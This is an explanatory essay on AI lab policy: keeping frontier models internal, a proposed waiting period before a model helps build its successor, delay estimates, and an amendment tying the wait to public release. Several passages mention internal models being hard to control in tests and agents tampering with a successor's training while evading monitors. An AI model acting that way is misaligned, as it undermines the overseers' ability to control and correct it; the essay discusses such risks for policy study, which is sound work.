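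A changed schedule is better evidence than developers' sense that they are working faster, which was wrong in METR's trial. But Sottiaux was writing two days after Astra's release and had a strong incentive to praise it. Teams also change their schedules for many reasons.

The advantage may also continue after a release. On September 8, five days after Astra came out, OpenAI announced that a next-generation model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI called the new model significantly more capable than Astra. Liberty asks whether a lab's private lead grows faster than its methods spread. If each unreleased model helps the lab finish the next one before rivals catch up with the previous one, releasing any single model won't end the lab's lead.

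In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects labs to hold models back for longer as a result. Releasing a model takes a lot of work that doesn't help with research, such as building safeguards and interfaces, arranging secure servers with cloud partners, and training the model to make slides. A lab that thinks it is close to superintelligence may decide that the extra sales aren't worth the delay. It may also hold models back because it fears that the public and the government will react badly to each new release that takes over people's jobs.

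Some employees want their companies to keep models internal because they fear that releasing them would be unsafe. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who described internal models as far more powerful than the public ones and hard to control in tests. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

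Unnamed sources can't show how many employees hold these views, and worried employees are more likely to speak to a reporter. Still, two dozen is a lot of people describing the same debate. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

One idea under discussion is to keep the most capable models inside the company and give outsiders only products built with them, in fields such as science and mathematics. The public already gets some results this way. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But keeping models internal would not reduce the risks to the company itself. As an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

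### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei wants a law that would make a company wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could make it much longer. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without people intervening or understanding what it does. Staff could still dogfood the new model on other work during the wait.

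Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version for each new model that "advances the frontier". *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this delay very substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

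A waiting period slows research by less than its own length, because researchers keep working with the older model. Suppose the next model would take 200 days to develop at the current pace, and the new model makes research 25% faster. If researchers could use the new model immediately, they would finish in 160 days. With a 90-day wait, they do 90 days of work at the old pace, then complete the remaining 110 days' worth in 88 days. The total is 178 days, so the wait has cost them 18. In general, if w is the length of the wait and s is how many times as fast research becomes with the new model:

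delay = w × (1 − 1/s)

This holds as long as the work continues past the end of the wait. If the new model doubled the speed of research, a 90-day wait would delay the work by 45 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by seven. The rule therefore delays research little while models are only slightly useful for it, and much more when they speed it up dramatically, which is when Amodei most wants to slow down.

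Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a more detailed model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It gave these median delays, each with a wide range of uncertainty:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
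| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though this is probably slightly too low. The figure is small because the company's other research continued. Amodei may still be right that six weeks matters a great deal commercially, since a rival could overtake Anthropic in that time.

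Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks it is much too short. In Lifland's view, making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so the two countries would have to slow down together, and Lifland would pause research now to seek an agreement. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because AI has great benefits. Amodei also favors talks with China on safety, and the government could lengthen the wait if 90 days proved inadequate. But a longer wait for American companies alone would use up more of the lead that Amodei wants to protect.

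The rule would also be hard to enforce, for much the same reasons that existing laws are. It would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", but a company can improve a model in ten small steps, none of them significant. Lifland's estimates generously assume that the wait applies to every improvement, however small. Someone would also have to decide which work enhances the next model. For example, it is unclear whether a company would break the rule if a new model repaired a networking tool that both the product team and the training team use. A regulator reading a quarterly summary could not judge such cases, though an evaluator working inside the company might be able to.

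### Patel's amendment

Patel accepts the waiting period but would start it only when the public gets the model. A company would have to give customers access to a model for at least 90 days before using it to build the next one. Patel argues that this would help companies improve alignment by learning from public use, alert governments to what AI can do, and keep the leading company from accumulating too much power in secret.

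One objection is that a model may be too dangerous to release, since someone might trick it into helping with a biological weapon and the company couldn't undo the harm by withdrawing the model afterward. Patel replies that a company with such poor safeguards has even less justification for letting the model build its successor. If its monitors can't catch a user making a weapon, they can't be relied on to catch a group of agents tampering with the next model's training. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, sums up this argument as taking the lower-stakes risk before the higher-stakes one.

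The reply works well for monitoring, which a company needs in both cases, but less well for misuse. Misuse is an exception to Patel's claim that the problems a company must solve before release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor. A model might behave well for anyone with good intentions and still be easy to trick. Such a model would be dangerous to release to millions of strangers, but much less dangerous to share with a few hundred researchers the company has vetted.

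The amendment would also give a lab that wanted to use a model for research a strong reason to finish its release safeguards promptly. But the lab would be tempted to release the model before those safeguards were ready, because every week spent on them would delay the start of the 90 days. Patel wants labs to take the time they need, so the rule would need a minimum safety standard for release.

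Public use might also reveal little about the danger that most concerns Patel. Customers use a model for recipes, contracts and web pages, but they don't give it control of a lab's training code. Patel suggests that companies might make public models refuse to do frontier AI research, so that rivals can't use them for it. Customers would then never try the model on the work that the company was waiting to give it. Ninety days of public use could reveal thousands of faults in the product, but the company would still have to test for itself how the model behaves when it helps build its successor.
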